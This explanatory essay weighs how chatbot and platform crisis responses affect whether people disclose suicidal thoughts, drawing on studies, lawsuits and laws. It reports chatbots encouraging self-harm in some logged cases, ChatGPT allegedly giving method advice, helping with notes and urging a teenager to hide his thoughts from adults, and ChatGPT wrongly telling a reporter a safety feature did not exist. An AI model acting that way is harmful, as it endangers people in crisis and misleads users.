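The closest analysis of logs is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which uses real conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In its next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm, sometimes with a referral, in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The same method could be used to examine whether users mention suicide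 again after different chatbot responses, but with 69 messages from an unusual group of users, the answer would be very uncertain.

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) describes an experiment that compared how openly people talked to a chatbot and to a robot over several sessions. The experiment did not vary how either responded to a crisis. Koko's trial varied the crisis response but did not track what users disclosed later.

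A company could combine these approaches without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly assign flagged users to different forms of a referral, such as one that the chatbot gives once and one that it repeats, and invite them to fill in an anonymous questionnaire some weeks later. Alternatively, it could use the software that decides when to show a banner. This software typically scores each message and acts above a cutoff, so users just above and just below the cutoff should be almost alike except that only the first group saw the banner. If those who saw it later reported hiding suicidal thoughts from the chatbot more often, the banner would be the likely cause.

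The questionnaire matters in both designs because users who mention suicide less often in the chat may be recovering. Researchers could use logs alone to answer the narrower question of how many people leave the conversation straight after a referral and how many come back. The companies already have that information.

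## Coded language and moves to other platforms

Because most posts on social platforms are public, unlike chatbot conversations, researchers have been able to observe for more than a decade how people respond when software blocks what they write. Many reword their posts, and some move to another site.

### Instagram's blocked hashtags

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and put a warning in front of others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 by people who presented eating disorders as a way of life. Many of these people misspelled the blocked tags so that the filter missed them but other members could still read them. Over time the spellings moved further from the originals. Groups that used the altered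 tags showed 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders. Georgia Tech's press release on the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), reports that posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

According to the press release's full title, banning words "makes it worse", but the study can't show that. Instagram was growing fast in those years, and the researchers had no similar community that Instagram had left alone for comparison. The people who learned the new tags were also probably the most committed. Suppose 100 people post under a tag and 20 of them often mention self-harm. If 50 of the other 80 lose interest after the ban, the group halves in size and the share who often mention self-harm doubles from 20% to 40%. The group then looks more dangerous, although nobody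 has changed what they write.

A follow-up study, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), suggests that people misspell tags to fit in with a group as well as to get past the filter. Newcomers drove the change in spelling by adopting the most extreme versions as they joined. Those who did stayed active for longer, and posts with stranger spellings got more likes. People who joined after the ban had no habit of using the ordinary tag. They were learning how the group wrote, and the spelling showed that they belonged. A private conversation with a chatbot has no group to fit into, so this part of the Instagram result probably doesn't carry over.

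When a platform bans a term, users adopt a substitute that the platform must ban in turn, and they shift to images and sounds that a text filter cannot read, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). The public radio station WBHM reported that similar videos remained easy to find after TikTok banned a popular weight-loss hashtag following complaints from European regulators. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the page, or having the search box suggest terms about recovery. The study did not test her suggestion, which resembles a chatbot showing a helpline banner and letting the conversation continue.

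### Substitute words for suicide

On TikTok, many people replace the word "suicide" with an invented word or a soundalike. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun told the University of Illinois news bureau that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide. She calls the substitutions "linguistic self-censorship". The platform seldom explains its decisions, so creators work out the limits by trial and error or copy what others do.

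People who use coded language may be avoiding a penalty that does not exist. Dash (2026), a technology writer, notes on his blog that some people use the best-known substitute only because they believe TikTok will punish the real word, and they do not want to test this. Such a false belief can last indefinitely because people who avoid the word never see what would happen if they used it. Chatbot users could hold a similar false belief. Someone who never mentions suicide because they assume that any mention would end the conversation will not learn that most current models would keep talking.

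Evidence that coded language gets posts past moderation is weaker than it looks. Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, examined 400 TikTok posts about self-harm without suicidal intent. They found that 97.5% of the accounts were still active and that none of the posts carried a warning from TikTok, and inferred that indirect language had helped the posts get past moderation. But they had excluded deleted posts and suspended accounts, so their sample could contain hardly anything that TikTok had caught. About a quarter of the posts came from hashtags that earlier research had linked to self-harm. The rest came from the feed of a simulated teenage account that spent 90 days liking and saving such videos. That feed supplied about 1,200 candidate posts, which is good evidence that TikTok recommends this material to users who show an interest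 in it.

Vera and Mohammadi (2026), in *Ephemerality as Stigma in Algorithmic Contexts*, studied 973 TikTok videos about self-injury and found that those that showed scars, used the language of addiction or included a trigger warning were more likely to become unavailable later. People usually add trigger warnings out of consideration for viewers, so a filter that flags these warnings would remove some of the more careful posts and leave the coded ones. Creators may also have deleted many of these videos themselves, perhaps because they regretted being so open.

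Many people still speak openly. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* analysed 188 posts under ten hashtags and found messages of hope and recovery alongside graphic accounts. A few people had posted while in acute distress and openly described suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows what share of all suicide-related content such posts make up. Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues note in *A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content* that platforms often ban explicit tags or users alter them, which makes the amount of this content very hard to estimate. Moderation therefore distorts the data needed to judge whether it works. Chatbot companies have a similar problem, because they cannot tell from their own logs whether users are hiding suicidal thoughts.

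### Getting past a filter and hiding from a helper

Someone who posts a substitute word wants other people to understand it. The software may miss the meaning, but friends and followers who know the word will understand it and can reply or get help. Coded posts therefore reword suicidal thoughts rather than conceal them, and the person posting may be asking for help as plainly as the platform seems to allow.

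A person who uses a substitute word may still lose some help. A helpline notice triggered by keywords won't appear if the software doesn't recognise the substitute, although TikTok recognises some and shows a crisis number when people search for them. Dash finds that people born in the last century usually don't know what the best-known substitute means. A parent or teacher who sees the post may therefore miss its meaning, even though a 15-year-old classmate understands it immediately.

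People may also tell a helper about their suicidal thoughts but not about what they do online. Bojanić (2025), in *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients*, surveyed British adults who had recently been suicidal and had been in contact with specialist mental health services. Of the 523 who had used the internet in connection with their suicidal thoughts, 70% had told a mental health professional about the thoughts, but only 27.5% had told their clinician about the internet use. Fear does not obviously explain the difference, since only about one patient in ten had been asked about their internet use. Patients who had looked up suicide methods were also no less likely to tell their clinician than those who had not, although they had more reason to expect an alarmed response. The participants volunteered for a survey on the subject, so they may be more open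 than most patients.

In a chatbot, the filter and the listener are part of the same service, so the distinction is harder to draw. Many users will type a substitute for "suicide" out of habit from TikTok, without meaning to hide anything. A language model trained on internet text can probably recognize the common substitutes, but a separate detector may need updating. Vague hints are harder for a chatbot to recognize because the user leaves out part of the meaning instead of replacing a word. The chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested did badly with such hints.

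### A closed community and the site that replaced it

In 2018 a large discussion platform closed a community where people talked about suicide, and some of its members moved to a new website with much looser rules. Because of the site's content, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has not named it. In December 2021 The New York Times reported that the site was drawing about six million page views a month, and identified 45 people who had spent time there and then died by suicide. By 2026 the site had been cited in connection with more than 130 deaths in the UK (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*).

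Critics of restriction can reasonably point to this case, because the platform's decision moved a conversation from a place with some rules to one with very few. But the number of deaths doesn't show how many the closure caused. People already close to suicide were the most likely to look for such a site, and some of those who died would have been in danger anywhere. Some may have found the new site through a search engine without belonging to the old community. A fair test would require knowing how many members of the old community moved and what happened to those who did not.

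Nobody can follow the second group. A person who stopped posting in 2018 may have recovered, found a kinder forum, read the new site without joining it, or died. When someone who moved to the new site dies, journalists and coroners learn about the move from the person's accounts, devices or family. Nobody investigates the people who left and got better, so the record of the closure consists almost entirely of its worst outcomes.

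British efforts to shut down the replacement show how hard it is to remove a site once it runs independently. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) provisionally found the provider in breach of the Online Safety Act, which requires services to protect people in the UK from illegal content, including encouragement to suicide. Ofcom also noted that the Act does not require a site to restrict what people in other countries see. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* set out a plan to seek a court order requiring other companies to withdraw their services from the site or block it. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000. In *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, Bennett (2026) reports that the site then blocked most British visitors, and that Ofcom said in July it could take no further legal action. People could still get in with a VPN, which disguises a user's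 location, according to the same report.

Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee in an October letter, *Online Safety Act*, that Ofcom can start the court process only while a site is still breaking the rules. It therefore cannot take a site to court once the site blocks British users, even if the site could easily reopen to them. He suggested that Parliament allow orders in advance, and orders that also cover copies of a site at other addresses. These powers would make it harder for site operators to move, but would do less to stop determined visitors with VPNs, who may be at higher risk than the casual visitors a block stops.

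### When closing a community reduces exposure

Studies of other banned communities suggest that most of the activity does not move. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two communities devoted to hatred of fat people and of Black people. More of their members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they joined did not become noticeably more hateful. The researchers could not see what the people who left did elsewhere.

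In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit banned them. One was made up of Donald Trump's supporters, and the other of men who blamed women for their lack of a partner. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the language of those who remained in the Trump community became more toxic.

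Whether closing a harmful community reduces harm overall depends on how many people move to another site and how much more dangerous that site is. Suppose 10,000 people read such a community on a large platform and one in 100, or 100 people, comes to serious harm because of it. If the platform closes it and 2,000 of them move to a harsher site, the closure does more harm than it prevents if more than five in 100 come to serious harm there. That may well happen with suicide, because a small site can put a person in crisis in touch with somebody who encourages them to kill themselves. The calculation also leaves out any support that the other 8,000 lose. This matters more for suicide than for hate speech, because research that Bojanić cites found that most people who join discussions about suicide want help from others who understand them, and that these exchanges can make them less suicidal.

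Reddit has also tried a milder measure called quarantine, which puts a warning screen in front of a community and stops recommending it. *Quarantined!* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2022) found that far fewer newcomers joined two quarantined communities, but that existing members went on using the same language. Quarantining a community about suicide might keep out people who would have come across it by chance, without sending its members to an unmoderated site.

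Many people come across suicide-related content by chance. A third of Bojanić's participants had found it accidentally while browsing, and 397 of the 500 who answered had not searched for any particular site or group. Search engines and large platforms largely determine what these people see, so closing a harmful community probably protects them. Closures do less for people who were looking for suicide methods, since they were more likely to seek out specific sites.

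The same people also often use both helpful and harmful sites. Of the 523 participants, 318 had looked for methods and 299 for support or help. Only 498 gave a reason for their searches, so at least 119 looked for both, and the real number is probably much higher. Bojanić cites an earlier British study in which most young people who had visited pro-suicide sites had also visited prevention sites. Another study found that people admitted to hospital after self-harm had mainly researched methods and deliberately avoided sources of help, so the overlap may be smallest among those in the most danger.

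A person who has moved to a worse site may still be within reach of help. Of the 502 participants who answered the question, 425 had seen a suicide prevention message online, and 193 of those had engaged with one, for example by following a link or calling the helpline. On average, they rated the messages as neither helpful nor harmful.

### Where chatbot users went

Chatbot companies have recently given many users a reason to switch platforms, but hardly anyone has measured whether they did. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats on 25 November 2025, after bereaved families sued it. The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. It had about 20 million monthly users at the time, so the change may have affected up to two million people. There seems to be no published count of how many of them turned to another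 app, gave a false age or stopped chatting.

Many teenagers could easily find a replacement for Character.AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, just before the change, 59% said they used ChatGPT and 9% said they used Character.AI. A teenager who moved from Character.AI to a ChatGPT account linked to a parent's would be using a service that can alert the parent, so changing platforms can lead to more safeguards as well as fewer. A repeat of the Pew survey could show changes in the use of large services, but it would probably miss the small companion apps that worry critics most.

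Companies also withdraw the chatbots themselves. Jaime Banks (2024) surveyed 58 people who had used Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, and some had tried to recreate their companion on another service. They were attached enough to answer a survey about the loss, so they were probably more likely to try this than the average user. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. It did not say how many of them left ChatGPT.

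Illinois created something closer to a test in August 2025, when it barred companies from offering therapy through AI. General chatbots such as ChatGPT remained available because the law applies only to products that offer therapy. Slingshot AI then blocked its mental health chatbot, Ash, in the state. The Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded the app saw a message in which the company argued that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot has a commercial interest in that argument, but some users may have gone from a chatbot with a dedicated crisis detector to one without. Ash's users in neighbouring states kept their access, so a survey of both groups would show whether those in Illinois turned to other chatbots, to people or to nobody.

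## Deaths, lawsuits and the rules that followed

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found that Sophie had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the log is nearly 1,800 pages long. She used ChatGPT mostly for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and editing her résumé, but she also told it about her suicidal thoughts.

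Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, quoted from the log in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). In early November 2024 Sophie wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. She said that she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her, and that she did not intend to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts. Neither the therapist nor Sophie's best friend ever learned of them. In December Sophie told her parents that she was suicidal, but she hid how serious it was, describing it as a passing crisis and saying they need not worry.

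ChatGPT had responded much as a mild crisis policy would require. It called Sophie brave, suggested a safety plan and medication, and told her to see a therapist and contact 988. Nobody knows whether she called. The advice to see a therapist was of little use because Sophie already had one and was deceiving her. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Sophie did not want to tell her therapist. ChatGPT also helped with the note Sophie left for her parents, after refusing at first.

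### Whether a chatbot should report

Reiley asks in her essay whether Harry should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have stepped in. She also asks whether a chatbot could withhold further advice until the user completes a safety plan. She compares Harry with human therapists, whose ethical codes limit confidentiality. A therapist who had heard what Sophie told Harry might have encouraged her to go into hospital or had her committed. Reiley does not claim that this would have saved Sophie.

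She then suggests that Sophie may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because Sophie feared those steps, and that talking to a chatbot "had fewer consequences". This is close to the critics' argument, though it comes from someone asking for more intervention. If Sophie lied to her therapist because the therapist could have her committed, she would have had a similar reason to lie to a chatbot that could alert her parents. Her parents would have received an alert only if she did not know the chatbot could send one, or knew and confided in it anyway.

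But Reiley admits she is guessing at the motive. In her later NPR interview she put more weight on shame, because Sophie had always been successful and saw falling apart as failure. Sophie also wrote to ChatGPT that her death would destroy her family. Either motive could make an alert to her parents as unwelcome as a hospital stay.

Reiley also believes that if her daughter had not been able to turn to the chatbot, more of Sophie's distress would have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents. She objected to ChatGPT praising Sophie's courage because, as the AI Incident Database quotes her, "Sophie was not brave because she was not telling a person."

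Stacey Freedenthal answered the essay within days in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), published by Speaking of Suicide. When she was 25, she wrote her parents a suicide note explaining that she had kept her thoughts secret on purpose. They never had reason to read it. She thinks it unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy, since people confided in diaries and prayers long before chatbots existed. If ChatGPT started notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else, she predicts, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". She grants that some critics of chatbots would welcome this, but she thinks it could be a major loss for people who cannot tell another person, provided that the chatbot gives no harmful advice. She calls the question tough and offers her answer "for now".

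Reiley and Freedenthal disagree mainly about what suicidal people do when they have no chatbot to confide in. Reiley expects some to tell a friend or parent, while Freedenthal expects many to tell nobody. Nobody has measured this, and Sophie's history can support either view. She told her parents something in December, while she was still using ChatGPT, so the chatbot had not stopped her from talking to people altogether. But she had also been misleading her therapist.

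The size of the loss Freedenthal predicts is uncertain. The studies of soldiers and outpatients suggest that most people who would disclose in private still do so when a professional may act on the answer. Chatbot users might react more strongly, because many chose a chatbot to avoid other people. One reader told Freedenthal he would switch to another AI if ChatGPT began reporting, and he had the technical skill to do so, which many users lack.

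### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint says that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him advice on suicide methods, helped him draft a note, ignored signs of earlier attempts and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. No court had ruled on these allegations when the latest reports appeared in December 2026.

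ChatGPT also gave Adam crisis resources many times. The Washington Post (2025) counted 74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of one suicide method in ChatGPT's messages to him. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Its count may be higher because it includes the suggestions about trusted people.

OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and been ignored, according to Claims Journal (2025). This is OpenAI's summary of what a distressed teenager typed, and those people may remember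 events differently. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check how either side selected from them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told PC Gamer that the response was "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use.

Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in another. A count of referrals would not reveal the harmful answer. Days after the suit, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations.

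The case fits poorly with the claim that referrals stop people from talking about suicidal thoughts. By either count, Adam kept talking to ChatGPT about suicide after dozens of referrals. If the complaint is right, ChatGPT contributed to concealment in a different way, by encouraging him to hide his thoughts from the adults around him.

In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with similar ones under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 cases, which Murphy paused until a trial judge could take over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 and said that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers had objected. By December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman,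 according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product with design defects, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If the families win this point, others would find it easier to sue, and companies would have a stronger reason to add any safeguard that a plaintiff could call feasible.

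Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly promoted suicide or failed to discourage it. These claims depend less on proving what caused any one death, because the alleged wrong is misleading the public.

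### Which failures lead to a lawsuit

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she intends to die, the company only shows her a helpline number, and she kills herself. The company's servers hold her dated messages, and her family may find the same messages on her laptop. A lawyer can then argue that the company knew, or could have known, and did not act. The Raine family makes this argument in its complaint, saying OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

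Suppose another user never mentions his suicidal thoughts because he has read that the company contacts parents or the police, and he also dies. His chats are about football and homework. His family would have no reason to suspect that the policy kept him quiet, and could not prove it if they did. There would be no lawsuit, and the company would not learn of the death.

A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore choose a heavier policy than one that wanted to prevent deaths. If a new alert prevented four deaths among people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but six other people died because it deterred them from disclosing theirs, two more people would die in total, yet the company would face up to four fewer lawsuits. These numbers are invented, and the alert might well prevent more deaths than it causes, but the company's legal exposure would fall either way.

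Some of the suits directly seek stronger responses. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, the suit alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reports a June claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent a death.

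Complaints about what a chatbot did and complaints about what the company failed to do call for different remedies. Stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice or discouraging a teenager from talking to adults need not give anyone a reason to hide suicidal thoughts. Much of the Raine complaint is about this kind of harm. But complaints that a company failed to end a conversation or call for help push it towards the responses people have most reason to fear.

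Human review adds to the pressure to send alerts. If software misses a warning, the company can say that nobody knew. If an employee reads the messages and decides against an alert, the company has a record of that decision, and a reviewer who worries about this may send the alert in doubtful cases. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. That case concerns a threat to others, as the Tarasoff ruling did, and a court might treat a threat of suicide differently.

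Someone hurt or traumatised during a needless police visit can also sue, and would have a record of the visit as evidence. So the incentive to escalate weakens as the response becomes more intrusive, though it may still be strong for parental alerts, which seldom cause the kind of harm people sue over.

Patients sometimes help professionals avoid this risk. One of Freedenthal's readers wrote that he tells every new clinician at the start that he will always deny suicidal thoughts, so that they can work together without exposing the clinician to liability. He said they had all accepted this. His clinical notes presumably record no risk of suicide. This is only one anonymous comment, but it shows how a professional and a patient can both prefer a false record.

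Reiley and her husband decided not to sue, and Reiley has campaigned for regulation instead. Other families have taken records like her daughter's log to court.

### Laws that count referrals

California and New York were among the first states to write rules for companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243 passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

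New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion chatbot's operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws require a referral, but as passed, neither requires a company to alert a relative or the police. Neither requires the chatbot to keep talking after the referral, so one that showed a helpline number and then refused to continue could comply with both.

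From July 2027 California will also require companies to report each year to its Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each company must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer could read that last phrase as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which would be close to a hard stop, although the law does not clearly require one.

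The number of referrals is a poor measure of whether anyone was helped. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users who mention suicide and decline every offer of outside help. One chatbot gives each user one referral, and the other repeats it after each of ten refusals. If every repetition counts, the first company reports 1,000 referrals and the second reports 11,000, though they reached the same number of people. False positives also raise the count, and a state official who saw it fall could not tell whether users were safer or had become less willing to mention suicide.

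California requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which could improve detection, though not of thoughts that users conceal. Neither law requires companies to report how many users called the crisis line, came back to the conversation, or later said in a survey that they had held something back. Companies could partly measure the first two by recording who taps a helpline link and who returns, but they would have to ask users about the third.

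The right to sue under the California law could add to the imbalance, because users may have a claim if they mentioned suicide and got no referral, but not if they got twenty referrals and stopped mentioning it.

### Who gets an alert, and who decides

The companies' alert systems go beyond what these two laws require. They differ most in how much say the user has.

| Measure | Who learns of the risk | Who sets it up | What the user can control |
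|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alerts for teenagers | A parent, after human review | Parent and teenager link their accounts | Little within the linked account |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact | An adult's chosen contact, after human review | The user, with the contact's agreement | Whether to have a contact, and who |
| Meta's alerts for teenagers | A parent, after human review, even if intent is ambiguous | Parental supervision of the account | Little within the supervised account |
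| Meta's planned emergency referrals | Emergency services, for any user at imminent risk | Meta | Nothing, beyond what the user types |
| OpenAI's police notifications | Police, for threats to others under its April 2026 policy | OpenAI | Nothing, beyond what the user types |

OpenAI introduced parental alerts and other controls after the Raine suit, Claims Journal reports. The timing suggests litigation sped them up, though the company may have been planning them already. They do not help if a teenager opens a second account or uses a chatbot without signing in.

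Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is the most relevant of these measures to concealment, because the user chooses in advance who may be notified. The user names an adult, who has to accept. If the user later writes about suicide or self-harm in a way that raises concern, ChatGPT tells them that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation first. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message by email, text or app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and encourages the contact to check in, but it includes no transcript.

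With a notice like this, Sophie's parents would have learned in November roughly what she told them in December. They still would not have known about her plan or that she was lying to her therapist. But they might have taken the notice more seriously than her reassurances, and they would have had an extra month. OpenAI withholds such details to protect privacy, which probably makes people more willing to name a contact. It also makes the alert easier for the user to explain away.

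The user receives the warning before the review, so it may prompt them to call the contact, which is the best result. It may also teach them that certain words bring an alert. A person who regrets having spoken can then say it was a joke, or avoid the subject next time. OpenAI has published nothing on how often either happens.

Few users may know about Trusted Contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, who uses ChatGPT, checked with her editor and several other users, and none had received notice of the feature. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account on a phone, and the app did not mention it during sign-up. When Lim asked about it by voice, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted. Users have to find the feature in the settings. OpenAI said it does not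 yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

A person who first hears of Trusted Contact during a crisis has to choose someone, send an invitation and wait for a reply. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before any emergency. She had earlier pointed out to NPR that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that a refusal from the chosen person could add to the user's distress. She would rather have a trained person join the conversation. Users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues were divided on that option.

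Whiteside's organisation held focus groups with people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Participants wanted something like Trusted Contact, which they could set up while thinking clearly, but they were in peer support groups and had already learned to tell others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because they tend to believe they are a burden. Sophie, who had told ChatGPT that she did not intend to tell anyone, would have been unlikely to set up a trusted contact.

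People who fear an alert will not sign up for an optional one, so it should cause little concealment but will miss many of those who are hiding suicidal thoughts. If a company imposes alerts, they cover more people in principle, but some of those people will respond by saying less.

### What one death can prove

Sophie's log disproves the claim that everyone who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist will also hide them from software, and Adam's disproves the claim that repeated referrals always end disclosure. Neither case shows what share of users behave this way, and a policy for hundreds of millions of people depends on that share.

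A death also doesn't show what a different rule would have done. Sophie's death fits the possibility that alerts save many lives, since she died without one. It fits about equally well with the possibility that alerts drive many people into silence, since the lack of one could explain why she spoke freely. Her death is therefore weak evidence for either. Similarly, the woman who credited her survival partly to being able to confide in ChatGPT may be right, but she cannot know what she would have done otherwise.

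The known cases are also skewed because reporters and lawyers mostly learn about people who left a chat log and had relatives who found it and were willing to speak. The 33 coordinated lawsuits, some of which do not involve a death, are little help in estimating how common such harm is when more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT.

Still, a complete log preserves the order of events, so a researcher can check whether a person's statements became vaguer or stopped after each referral. One log would prove little, because shifts in mood could have the same effect, but several hundred, including those of people who survived, could reveal a pattern.

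Reiley has asked OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Altman declines to do this without the users' consent. He has said that experts "also aren't sure what to do" about suicide and chatbots. Reiley replied that researchers have clearly said they need the data. The privacy objection is serious, since some of these people chose a chatbot so that nobody would know. OpenAI could address this objection by asking users in advance whether researchers may read their conversations after their death, much as people register as organ donors, though some who agreed might then write more guardedly.

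## Weighing lost disclosure against missed emergencies

Even a company with complete records would have to decide how many disclosures it would give up for each emergency it caught. Calculation can't determine the right number, but it can show which facts matter most. The values in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a chatbot.

### How much silence an alert can afford

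Suppose a group of people would disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that gives a referral and keeps talking, and that this conversation is worth t to each of them. The company then starts to escalate further in a share s of these cases, for instance by alerting a relative. Each person it escalates gains an extra value e, net of any harm from the alert. A share d of the original group stops disclosing because of the alerts, and we assume for now that they gain nothing.

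Without alerts, the average value per person is t. With alerts it is (1 − d)(t + s·e). Alerts therefore do better only if

(1 − d)(t + s·e) > t, which means d < s·e / (t + s·e).

Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to each person who discloses suicidal thoughts (t = 1), the company escalates one case in ten (s = 0.1), and each escalation adds a benefit of 4. For 100 people who disclose, the conversations are worth 100 and the alerts add 40. The alerts then do more good than harm as long as they deter fewer than 28.6% of the people who would otherwise disclose. If each escalation adds only 1, the limit is 9.1%.

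The studies of soldiers and outpatients suggest that between a sixth and two-fifths of people who would report suicidal thoughts in private stay silent when a professional may intervene. If chatbot users reacted the same way to alerts, each escalation would have to be worth at least twice as much as the conversation to justify the policy at the low end of that range, and nearly seven times as much at the high end. A visit from a sister could easily be worth that to someone about to make an attempt, but a worrying text message to the parents of someone with passive thoughts probably isn't. If an escalation harms the person on balance, as detention seems to have done in borderline cases around Pittsburgh, the policy does harm even if nobody goes quiet.

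The limit also depends on what people do after they stop disclosing openly. Someone who starts hinting may still get half the benefit of the conversation, which would raise the limit in the first example from 28.6% to 44.4%. Someone who moves to a service that encourages suicide may be worse off than if they had never spoken. If that harm is as large as the benefit of the original conversation, the limit falls to 16.7%.

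### When the people in most danger go quiet first

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to hide suicidal thoughts, which is probably wrong. Freedenthal points out on Speaking of Suicide that some people hide their intentions because they don't want anyone to stop them. Those people, whom an alert is meant to help, have the strongest reason to avoid one. Morrin (2026) similarly observes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the psychiatric patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

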